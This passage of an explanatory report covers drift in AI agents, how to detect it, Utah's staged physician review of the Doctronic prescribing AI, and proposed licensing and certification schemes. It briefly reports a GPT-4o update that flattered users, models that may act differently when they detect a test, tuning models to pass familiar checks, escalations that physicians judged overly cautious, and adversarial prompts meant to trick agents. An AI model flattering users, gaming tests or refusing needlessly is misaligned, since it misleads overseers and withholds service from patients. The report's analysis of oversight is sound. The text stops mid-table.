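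### The agent modifies itself

An agent may also rewrite its own instructions or procedures. James Hennessy, a lawyer interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive, warns that an agent approved in January might work substantially differently by July.

The evidence so far comes mostly from experiments. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 300 studies, mainly of medical imaging, and treats self-improvement in the clinic as an aspiration rather than a solved problem. There seems to be no published case of a medical agent in routine use that became worse by rewriting itself, perhaps because few hospitals have let agents rewrite themselves.

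Hua and colleagues tested a cautious version of self-modification. An AI model compared an agent's failed attempts at a task with its attempts under closer guidance, then revised the written procedure. The researchers kept the new procedure only if it did better than the old one on separate tasks. On further tasks of the same kind, accuracy rose by 33 to 55 percentage points. The revisions changed only the written procedure, not the model's weights, so anyone could compare the new version with the old one. But the tests covered only the kind of work each procedure was written for, so they couldn't show whether a revision would harm the agent's other work.

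Without such a check, an agent might keep adding notes without improving. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, GPT-5.4 recorded a growing share of the facts about how its environments worked, but it continued to perform far worse than the other models shown.

### How companies can detect drift

The main methods of detecting drift find different problems, so a company will usually need more than one.

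| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test cases | Worse performance on known tasks | Anything the cases don't cover |
| Monitoring of inputs | New kinds of patients or tasks | Changes in the agent itself |
| Audits of outcomes | Harm in real work | Harm that is recent, rare or unrecorded |
| Comparison with the previous version | What an update changed | Small losses that add up over many updates |

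Testing on fixed cases is the simplest method, but it finds only the problems someone thought to test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and Anthropic's usual tests missed the effect of the length limit. Suppliers can also tune a model to do well on familiar cases, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying AI systems safely, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh set that reflects new conditions.

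Detecting a small loss in accuracy requires many test cases. If an agent's true accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, a company that tests the old and new versions on separate sets of cases needs about 1,800 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the loss, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Running the same cases through both versions and looking at the answers that changed is more efficient. If the update breaks 4% of the answers and fixes 1%, about 430 cases are enough.

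*RADE* also proposes a simple measure of how much an update has changed an agent's decisions:

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

An invoice agent's outcomes might be to pay, to hold the payment or to ask an employee. If the company runs 1,000 past invoices through both versions and gets different outcomes for 40, D is 4%. An employee can then review those 40 changes, some of which may be improvements. D won't detect cases where both versions pay but the new one pays the wrong amount, so the company has to check the amounts too.

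If the company compares each version of the agent only with the previous one, it can miss a slow decline, just as a hospital can if it reviews only a physician's last 24 months. The company should therefore also compare each new version's results with those from the agent's first approval.

Some answers will change even without an update, because most models include some randomness. In *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*, Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues (2026) showed three models the same 300 X-rays twice, a month apart, with no new release in between. All three models reversed some of their decisions about whether a bone was broken. The paper's counts of these reversals don't match its accuracy figures, so their number is unclear. The suppliers may also have made unannounced changes during the month. In *AI in respiratory care*, six systems answered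 the same questions every day for a week, and their accuracy showed no trend. Before blaming an update for changed answers, a company can run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary without one.

Monitoring inputs can give an early warning. A company could compare this month's invoices with those it used to approve the agent, and notice that more were foreign before many payments went wrong. But this would not have revealed Anthropic's faults, because the problem wasn't in what users were asking.

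Ordinary software alarms would probably have missed them too. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), alarms based on error rates don't go off after a silent update, because the agent still returns an answer and the software can't identify it as bad. The paper estimates that such changes take 24 hours to several weeks to detect. It recommends also monitoring the answers, for example their length and similarity to earlier ones.

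A change in output format can cause problems even if the model is just as capable. *Test Before You Deploy* cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, largely because the later version put extra formatting marks around its code. The model hadn't necessarily become worse at programming, but any company that ran its code automatically would have had a serious problem.

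Outcome audits come closest to measuring what the company cares about, but they are slow. A supplier may take weeks to complain about a missing payment, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. The choice of outcome also matters. OpenAI measured whether users liked the new GPT-4o, and they did, partly because it flattered them. Laurenzo got useful evidence sooner by examining how the agent worked, as a proctor does with a surgeon.

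Basile Njei, a physician interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive, suggests that independent "verifier agents" could continually check the AI models used in clinics. These agents could review far more cases than people can, but they would also run on models that suppliers update, so someone would have to check them for drift too.

Customers have limited ability to check a model from outside. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers had terms that ban or might discourage independent testing. They propose that suppliers fully retest a model if its capabilities or its refusals of harmful requests change by more than a set amount. Suppliers would also update their documentation after smaller shifts in behavior and disclose, by a deadline, any change to components such as instructions, safety filters or tools. The proposed numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and a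 supplier could still tune its model to stay just within them.

### Decline or replacement?

Outdated knowledge and cluttered memory are the changes most like a physician's decline. Both can develop slowly while the agent seems to work normally, and comparing the agent with a fixed baseline and current guidelines can reveal them. They are easier to reverse than a physician's decline, though. A company can restore an agent's memory from last month in minutes, while a surgeon whose skills have declined may need months of practice.

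When a supplier replaces the model, it is as if a new physician had taken over under the old one's name. The new model may well be better, but the track record comes from the old one. Retuning is harder to classify because a retuned model keeps much of the old one's ability. But even a modest update can break answers that used to be right, so a company would be safer treating a retuned model as a replacement until tests show otherwise.

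The other changes have less exact parallels. An agent with new tools or serving software is like a surgeon who moves to a different hospital, where her results may change even though her skill hasn't. If a surgeon's patients change, her privileges may no longer suit the work, even if she is as good as before. An agent that adds a note about a supplier is learning on the job, but one that rewrites its own instructions may have become a different practitioner without anyone's approval.

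Physicians usually decline over years, but each of the faults at OpenAI and Anthropic began and ended within five weeks. A hospital that reviewed its agents every eight months, as Stony Brook reviews its physicians, could have missed all of them.

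## What happened when Utah applied staged review to a prescribing AI?

In December 2025, an AI agent built by the company Doctronic began handling prescription renewals for patients in Utah. The state had approved it for a fixed list of drugs and required physicians to check its work in three stages, much as a hospital checks a surgeon with a new privilege.

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorize prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, runs for 12 months from its signing on October 23 and 24, 2025. The program went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), but many reports date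 it to January 2026 because the state announced it on January 6 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

### What the AI may do

Suppose a patient with high blood pressure has no refills left. He proves his identity online and photographs his pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks him whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. If the case fits the guidelines, the AI approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it sends the case to a physician.

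The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician. The list of drugs approved for renewal originally had 192 entries, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. The list works like a surgeon's list of privileges, but it is very broad and includes vitamin C and melatonin as well as blood thinners and heart drugs.

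Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has seen it. The state promised not to discipline physicians merely for lending their names, though injured patients can still sue. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for such injuries.

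Doctronic's main evidence beforehand was its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But urgent care differs from renewing long-term prescriptions, so this was a bit like judging a surgeon's request to do hernia repairs by her results in gallbladder surgery.

### Three stages of review

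The contract's stages closely follow focused and then ongoing review:

| Patients | What physicians review | Hospital counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Prospective proctoring in a focused review |
| Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward | Retrospective review of a surgeon's first independent cases |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, escalated cases each quarter, and overall performance and outcomes each year | Ongoing review |

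The number of cases is much larger than in a hospital, where Dr. Hale needed only five proctored operations and five reviewed ones. But the contract is vaguer about what counts as passing. It lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, without setting a minimum for any of them. It also doesn't specify what would return the AI to full review. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the state can ask for a plan to fix the problem. The state can also end the agreement at any time for any reason, and Doctronic would have no right to a hearing like the one Hale received.

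News reports disagree about two of the rules. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the contract requires checks for the first 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state changed the rule. Each group of drugs can now advance separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, but still needs the state's approval.

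The new rule is better, because hundreds of correct allergy pill renewals are little evidence of how well the AI handles blood thinners. It also requires much more review. The contract sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, and if those are the groups, physicians would have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could advance. Drugs in the same group can still differ in important ways. Aspirin and the blood thinner apixaban are in the same class, so simple aspirin renewals could help apixaban advance.

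The sources also conflict on the second stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in that stage, but the contract requires a review of every decision. The state's list of changes to the contract doesn't mention this requirement, so it still seems to apply. The 10% figure probably comes from the third stage.

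### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026, when physicians were still checking every renewal in advance. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the AI's recommendation in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the AI's escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

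For every 100 requests, this works out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First reviewer agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First reviewer wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 4 |
| Renew | Neither reviewer accepted the renewal as it stood | 2 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

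Fierce Healthcare calls the sample in the state's data sheet small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals and the first reviewers would have questioned roughly 16 of them. The true rate of agreement could then plausibly be from 86% to 94%.

The 97% figure favors the AI because the second physician reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. If second reviewers had also examined the accepted renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in only about 83% of cases.

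The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the renewal might look fine to both reviewers. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this problem and asked whether Doctronic should be required to have access to a patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists improved requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

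The disagreements seem to have been mild. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months in, Doctronic had rated the risk in each disputed case as none, minor or minor to moderate. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages.

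### What does agreement prove?

High agreement is less impressive when most requests are routine. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, physicians favored renewal in about three-quarters of all requests, so a program that approved everything would have matched them about 75% of the time. The AI's decisions matched the first reviewer's view in about 85% of cases, which gives a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.6.

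That is far above the 0.11 among the radiologists who scored disputed scans, but the comparison is biased in the AI's favor. The radiologists scored cases independently, while the Utah physicians, who worked for Doctronic, approved or questioned a decision the AI had already made. A tired or loyal reviewer might accept a doubtful renewal that he wouldn't have written.

Physicians also disagree with each other. When a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, he sided with the AI about two-thirds of the time. The state told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, but its slides give no figures. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish how often physicians and the AI disagree, alongside a measured rate of disagreement among physicians.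 The fairest way to measure both rates would be to have two physicians judge the same randomly chosen cases without seeing the AI's answer.

Such a baseline matters even more for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants under a separate Utah agreement. According to a comparison by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reviewers must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements and then nine. Legion must meet both thresholds to advance, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

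Doctronic's AI would have failed this test at both 91% and 97%. Legion has an easier task, though, because it handles a narrower set of drugs and must escalate any patient who is pregnant, suicidal or showing signs of mania.

Chance also affects who passes:

| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |
| 98% | 44% | Less than 1% |
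| 99% | 89% | 46% |

If two good psychiatrists agree on only 95% of renewals, an equally good AI will almost certainly fail. To pass, the AI would have to be unusually cautious or its reviewers unusually willing to agree with it. Legion could improve its score by escalating every doubtful case, which is safe but defeats some of the purpose. Its reviewers might also hesitate to record a fifth disagreement if they knew it would delay the program. Doctronic's contract avoids this pressure by having no pass mark, but the state has to decide case by case how much disagreement to accept.

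### What the stages can detect

By the rule of three, even if 250 cases passed without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1.2%, or 12 patients in every 1,000. That rate would be for the AI and the physician together, because in the first stage a physician checks each renewal before the patient gets the drug. To learn how safe the AI is alone, the state has to count the errors that physicians caught.

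The table shows the approximate chance that the reviewed cases include at least one error, assuming that errors are independent:

| Cases reviewed | If 1% of decisions are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (first stage) | 92% | 22% |
| 1,000 (second stage) | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 50 (a monthly sample) | 40% | 5% |
| 100 (a larger monthly sample) | 63% | 10% |

A reviewer must still recognize the error, so the chance of detecting it is lower.

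The second stage is the most informative, because the AI acts before anyone checks it and physicians then examine every decision. The monthly samples in the third stage are much less informative. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are wrong. With a 5% sample, it would take six months to reach a 95% chance that the reviewed cases included at least one error. By then, about 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal.

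Sampling is better at detecting a sudden, large fault. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 10%, a sample of 50 would contain three or more errors 89% of the time. At the old rate, that would happen about 1% of the time, so three errors would be a sensible trigger for a closer review.

Besides sampling, Doctronic's contract provides for a second AI model to check every patient interaction and for alerts about dangerous drug combinations. These checks and alerts could find errors that a 5% sample would miss, but Doctronic runs them itself, and the second model may have the same weaknesses as the first.

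### The medical board objects

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a refill requires clinical judgment because a physician may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without that assessment, patients who keep renewing could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

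The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. It also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said such recommendations should come out of public meetings. The board only advises the state, so it couldn't stop the program on its own.

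The state had a good case for continuing the first stage, when a physician could stop any bad renewal. But that case didn't address the board's concern about the later stages, when the AI would act first. The board compared the AI with a careful physician, but Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time might improve on ordinary care, even if it falls short of a careful physician.

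Utah also made a procedural mistake when it consulted individual clinicians but not the body that advises the state on licensing physicians. Hospitals try to avoid this mistake by having the board hear from the medical staff before it grants a privilege. Utah and the advisory body have since set up a working group that discusses proposed pilots.

### Outside evaluation and the October expansion

The results published in May came from Doctronic's own physicians, so the state also began an independent review of physician agreement. Its results do not seem to be public yet. Outside testers had also tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the state concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to ordinary users.

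In early October, Utah announced new health care pilots and a larger role for outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). State-approved evaluators will now vet new proposals clinically and technically. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

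The expansion goes beyond refills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne creams to adults who haven't had them before. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription in advance. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week. The two other new pilots, August AI for refills and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by October 8.

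The state's rules for Nolla and Expect Fitness fill some of the gaps in Doctronic's contract. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, an AI needs at least 95% agreement and must never have missed a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. A critical system failure or severe adverse event pauses independent prescribing and returns the AI to full physician review, much as a trigger at a hospital starts a focused review. ASCO AI in Oncology describes shorter intervals between the later reviews than the state does, and it mentions one physician where the state mentions two.

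Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal law is a separate problem. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled no plan to intervene in the refill program.

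### Renewal and changes to the model

Doctronic's agreement was due to expire in late October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, which the company must request at least 30 days before the agreement expires, while the state's FAQ mentions up to two extensions. Unless the state grants an extension, the AI automatically loses its permission. No decision seems to have been announced.

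The state may have had little evidence for that decision. Seven months into the program, the AI was still in the first stage, with physicians approving every prescription renewal. If it was still in that stage in October, the state had no results from the AI working without prior approval. A hospital would be in the same position if a surgeon came up for reappointment while a proctor was still watching all her operations.

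A change to Doctronic's AI model doesn't restart the review. The contract doesn't name a model version or require the system to return to the first stage after an update. It provides for regular updates to the AI's clinical guidelines and for the use of patient outcomes in its training. The state must approve amendments to the proposal in writing, but the contract doesn't make clear whether a new model would count as an amendment.

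One likely change is to make the AI less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The aim is reasonable, since physicians thought 31% of escalations were unnecessary. But a less cautious AI might also approve some of the 69% that it had been right to escalate. The earlier agreement rate wouldn't cover those cases, because the older version never recommended renewing them.

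Mello warned about this kind of change, in which a company substantially alters a tool after approval and faces less scrutiny than it did the first time. The state has begun to consider the problem, but its slides for the medical board include checks for model drift only as part of one of several long-term ideas for regulating medical AI.

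## What other schemes would license or recertify AI agents?

Utah's contract with Doctronic leaves open whether a new AI model needs a new review. Other schemes deal with changes more directly. Some would retest an AI system every year or every quarter, one lets a manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance, and one would withdraw approval when the agent changes. Several are still proposals.

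### Licensing AI as if it were a clinician

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. The FDA had by then cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. As Dattani (2025) explains in *From Software to Practitioner*, Bressman and colleagues think device rules don't suit general-purpose models, because developers update them often and nobody can list all their medical uses in advance. It can also be unclear who is responsible when one company builds a model and others adapt it.

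Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, outlines steps for licensing clinical AI. The AI would first take "national board examinations" and then complete a supervised "residency" at accredited health centers. Its license would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much supervision. Each hospital's AI committee would then decide which of those functions to allow locally, much as hospitals grant privileges to physicians, and could withdraw permission for one if results fell below its thresholds.

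In Penn LDI's outline, the AI would retake an updated set of tests every year, and the licensing board would review its clinical results. The board could also act on complaints by putting the AI on probation, requiring a fix, or suspending or revoking the license. It would list disciplined models in a public database, unlike the National Practitioner Data Bank, which patients can't see. Ideally a new federal board would run the system, but the FDA could keep its role before release and state medical boards could handle discipline. The outline doesn't include a retest after each update, even though frequent updates are one of the reasons for the proposal.

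In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan for AI that works with little or no supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman applied it to a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would have to match or beat the median recent test-taker on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its license would last one or two years and might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Congress would create a federal office, funded by developers' fees, to certify these systems, and states would have to accept its decisions.

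The two plans differ in what they license. Bressman and colleagues would license the base model and leave local permission to hospitals. Bergman would license an AI for a particular setting, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer." He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, as evidence that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results elsewhere. His version is closer to approving a configuration, but it could be expensive because, taken literally, it would require 500 supervised trials for an AI used in 500 clinics.

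A third proposal, by Patel and Blumenthal, has much the same stages. According to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*, they don't mean physician certification to be a "literal blueprint."

### Objections to licensing

The examinations are probably the weakest part of these plans. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) notes that an early version of ChatGPT passed the US licensing exam in 2023. Bergman's standard, the median score of human candidates, is stricter than a pass, but current models would probably meet it easily. The exam works for physicians partly because they have also spent years treating patients under supervision. An AI could get the same score without the practical skills that usually go with it, and it may have seen some of the questions in training.

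The supervised period therefore matters more, but Bergman's description doesn't include the number of cases or the pass mark. In Utah, those details largely determined what the review could detect.

Physicians also disagree about whether AI should ever work alone. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, as saying "physicians have to be in the loop." It also describes a JAMA opinion piece, co-written by Emanuel, arguing that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. If Whyte is right, an AI license adds less, because a licensed physician is already responsible for each decision.

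Some advocates want states to act without waiting for Congress. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of health care provider that states could pay. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would separate informational licenses from autonomous ones, and preventive care from critical care. It also states that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. *Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union that represents health workers, reports fears that employers could use such language against safe staffing rules. The union has jobs to protect, but it also fairly asks who would be accountable for an AI's mistakes.

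Under Bressman and colleagues' licensing plan, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for higher-risk work, and the developer for lower-risk work that the AI does more independently. Hospitals and physicians may object. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Under the licensing plan, a small hospital could be liable for the riskiest uses of a system it has little ability to test.

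### Approving software changes in advance

The FDA already lets a manufacturer get some changes to a device approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

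Suppose a company sells software that finds suspicious spots on lung scans and expects to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan for these updates might specify 2,000 test scans and a minimum accuracy. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release each retrained version that passes the test. But if it also wants the software to find broken ribs, it will probably need a new application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* confirms that changes covered by a plan don't each need a new application, while some other changes still do.

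The FDA authorized the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly given it the power. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Unlike a surgeon's privileges, a plan has no expiry date, and the manufacturer runs the tests itself.

This works best when the manufacturer controls the software and can predict how it will change. A company that builds a device on another company's language model may not be able to do either, because the supplier decides when to update the model and what to change. Asking the supplier for advance notice and staying with a fixed version would help only temporarily.

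The company could also specify the tests a new model must pass, rather than describe the model itself. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) calls a change control plan "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved." This would cover models that don't exist yet, but the result would depend heavily on the choice of tests, as it did with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

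A simpler option is to give the model less to do. Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get devices cleared, describes an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but the product follows a fixed protocol. Changing the model could still cause misunderstandings, though it shouldn't change the protocol.

### The FDA's latest position on monitoring

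In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This approach would test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model. The tests would cover, for example, whether the AI recognizes emergencies and whether an agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer might then have to show how the device performs on real cases.

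After release, the manufacturer could repeat the original tests, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and monitor for drift. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of this monitoring.

The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics favors this trade because a study before release covers only one version of the model, and monitoring can find problems nobody predicted. The trade would also save Innolitics' clients money. But it would expose patients to some problems that a longer study might have caught. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed this kind of trade, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the FDA may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring.

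The American Hospital Association wants the FDA's reports of harmful events to include problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

The FDA suggests that model developers could help device makers that depend on their models by voluntarily filing confidential information with the agency, including commitments to give notice of updates. It recognizes that developers have little incentive to do so.

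None of this is policy, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not even draft guidance. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency had received more than 500 comments by the fall, and they disagreed widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), for example, supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm its errors could do, but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued final guidance on change control plans in December 2024.

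### The Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals

Hospitals have had their own guidance since September 2025, from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, summarize its main requests. A hospital should:

- set up a committee with clinical, technical and legal expertise to oversee AI and report to the hospital's board
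- test each tool on its own patients' data before using it
- keep checking for errors, bias and drift, more often for tools closer to patient care
- report safety problems confidentially to an independent organization
- tell patients when AI directly affects their care, and get consent where relevant

The guidance doesn't bind hospitals. The Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation when Palmieri and colleagues wrote in December 2025, and doesn't seem to have done so since. The guidance could still matter in court, as accreditation standards did in the *Darling* case.

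The main criticism is cost. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Cohen says people at large hospital systems have told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. The lower figure would pay for a year of ongoing review for about 6,000 practitioners, at the $50.20 per practitioner that six hospital systems spent. Cohen's figures are secondhand, and a simple tool should cost less. But nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of those would have to trust the vendor or do without the tool.

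Many hospitals were doing less than the guidance asks. Palmieri and colleagues cite research finding that 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked it for bias.

They also argue that it is inefficient for thousands of hospitals to repeat the same work. A hospital doesn't assess a new surgeon from scratch, because a state has already licensed her, but no agency licenses AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to do the shared testing. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that large vendors would dominate the laboratories. Even with shared testing, each hospital would need some checks of its own, because the same tool can perform differently with different staff and patients.

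### Autonomy certificates

Outside medicine, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose certificates that limit how independently an agent may act. They define five levels by the role of the user. For an invoice agent, the levels might look like this:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps with an invoice when an employee asks |
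| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with an employee, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, but asks for advice about unfamiliar suppliers |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but needs approval for large payments |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every payment itself, while an employee can only watch or shut it off |

To get a certificate, a developer would give an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case," meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would then run its own private tests.

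The certificate would cover a particular model with its prompts and tools in a particular environment. It would have no fixed expiry date, but a change to any of these could invalidate it. The developer would then have to submit the updated agent and new evidence, although a minor change might get a faster review.

This renewal rule tracks changes to the configuration more closely than an annual test does, but it could be demanding. An agent that used "deepseek-chat" through all ten of its releases would have needed a new review about every two months, and the developer would have had to know about each release. Feng and colleagues don't list memory among their examples of what a certificate covers, so an agent might accumulate misleading notes for a year without needing renewal.

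A certificate also wouldn't show that the agent is good at its job. A level 4 agent might ask for approval of every large payment and still get many of the amounts wrong. Feng and colleagues recognize that users may approve actions without looking carefully.

Their suggested test makes this distinction harder to see. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then testers give it increasing help until it reaches a required score. An agent that is bad at the work will need more help, so a low autonomy level might reflect incompetence rather than caution. The certificates remain a proposal, and nobody appears to have issued one.

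### AIUC-1

Companies can already get an AI agent certified under AIUC-1, a commercial standard. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. According to Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, the standard has more than 50 safeguards, the certificate is annual, and outside testers check the agent every quarter. That source's author belongs to the consortium behind the standard.

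Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit under the standard, reports that an auditor must examine the agent's code, configuration and logs. The agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make it misbehave. These prompts are a good way to find out whether a stranger can trick an invoice agent into sending money, but they are less useful for checking whether it reads ordinary foreign invoices correctly.

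Zeltser, who writes about security certifications, points out that a vendor can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. He also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Without those results, a customer who sees a valid certificate in November might be relying on an audit from January.

arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that a single small company is behind the standard. According to an anonymous wiki entry, *AIUC-1*, that company also issues the certificates, while an accredited auditor independently collects the evidence. The auditor provides some protection, but the company still has a commercial interest in certifying more agents.

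### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What it approves | Who tests | Evidence | Expiry | What prompts an early review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
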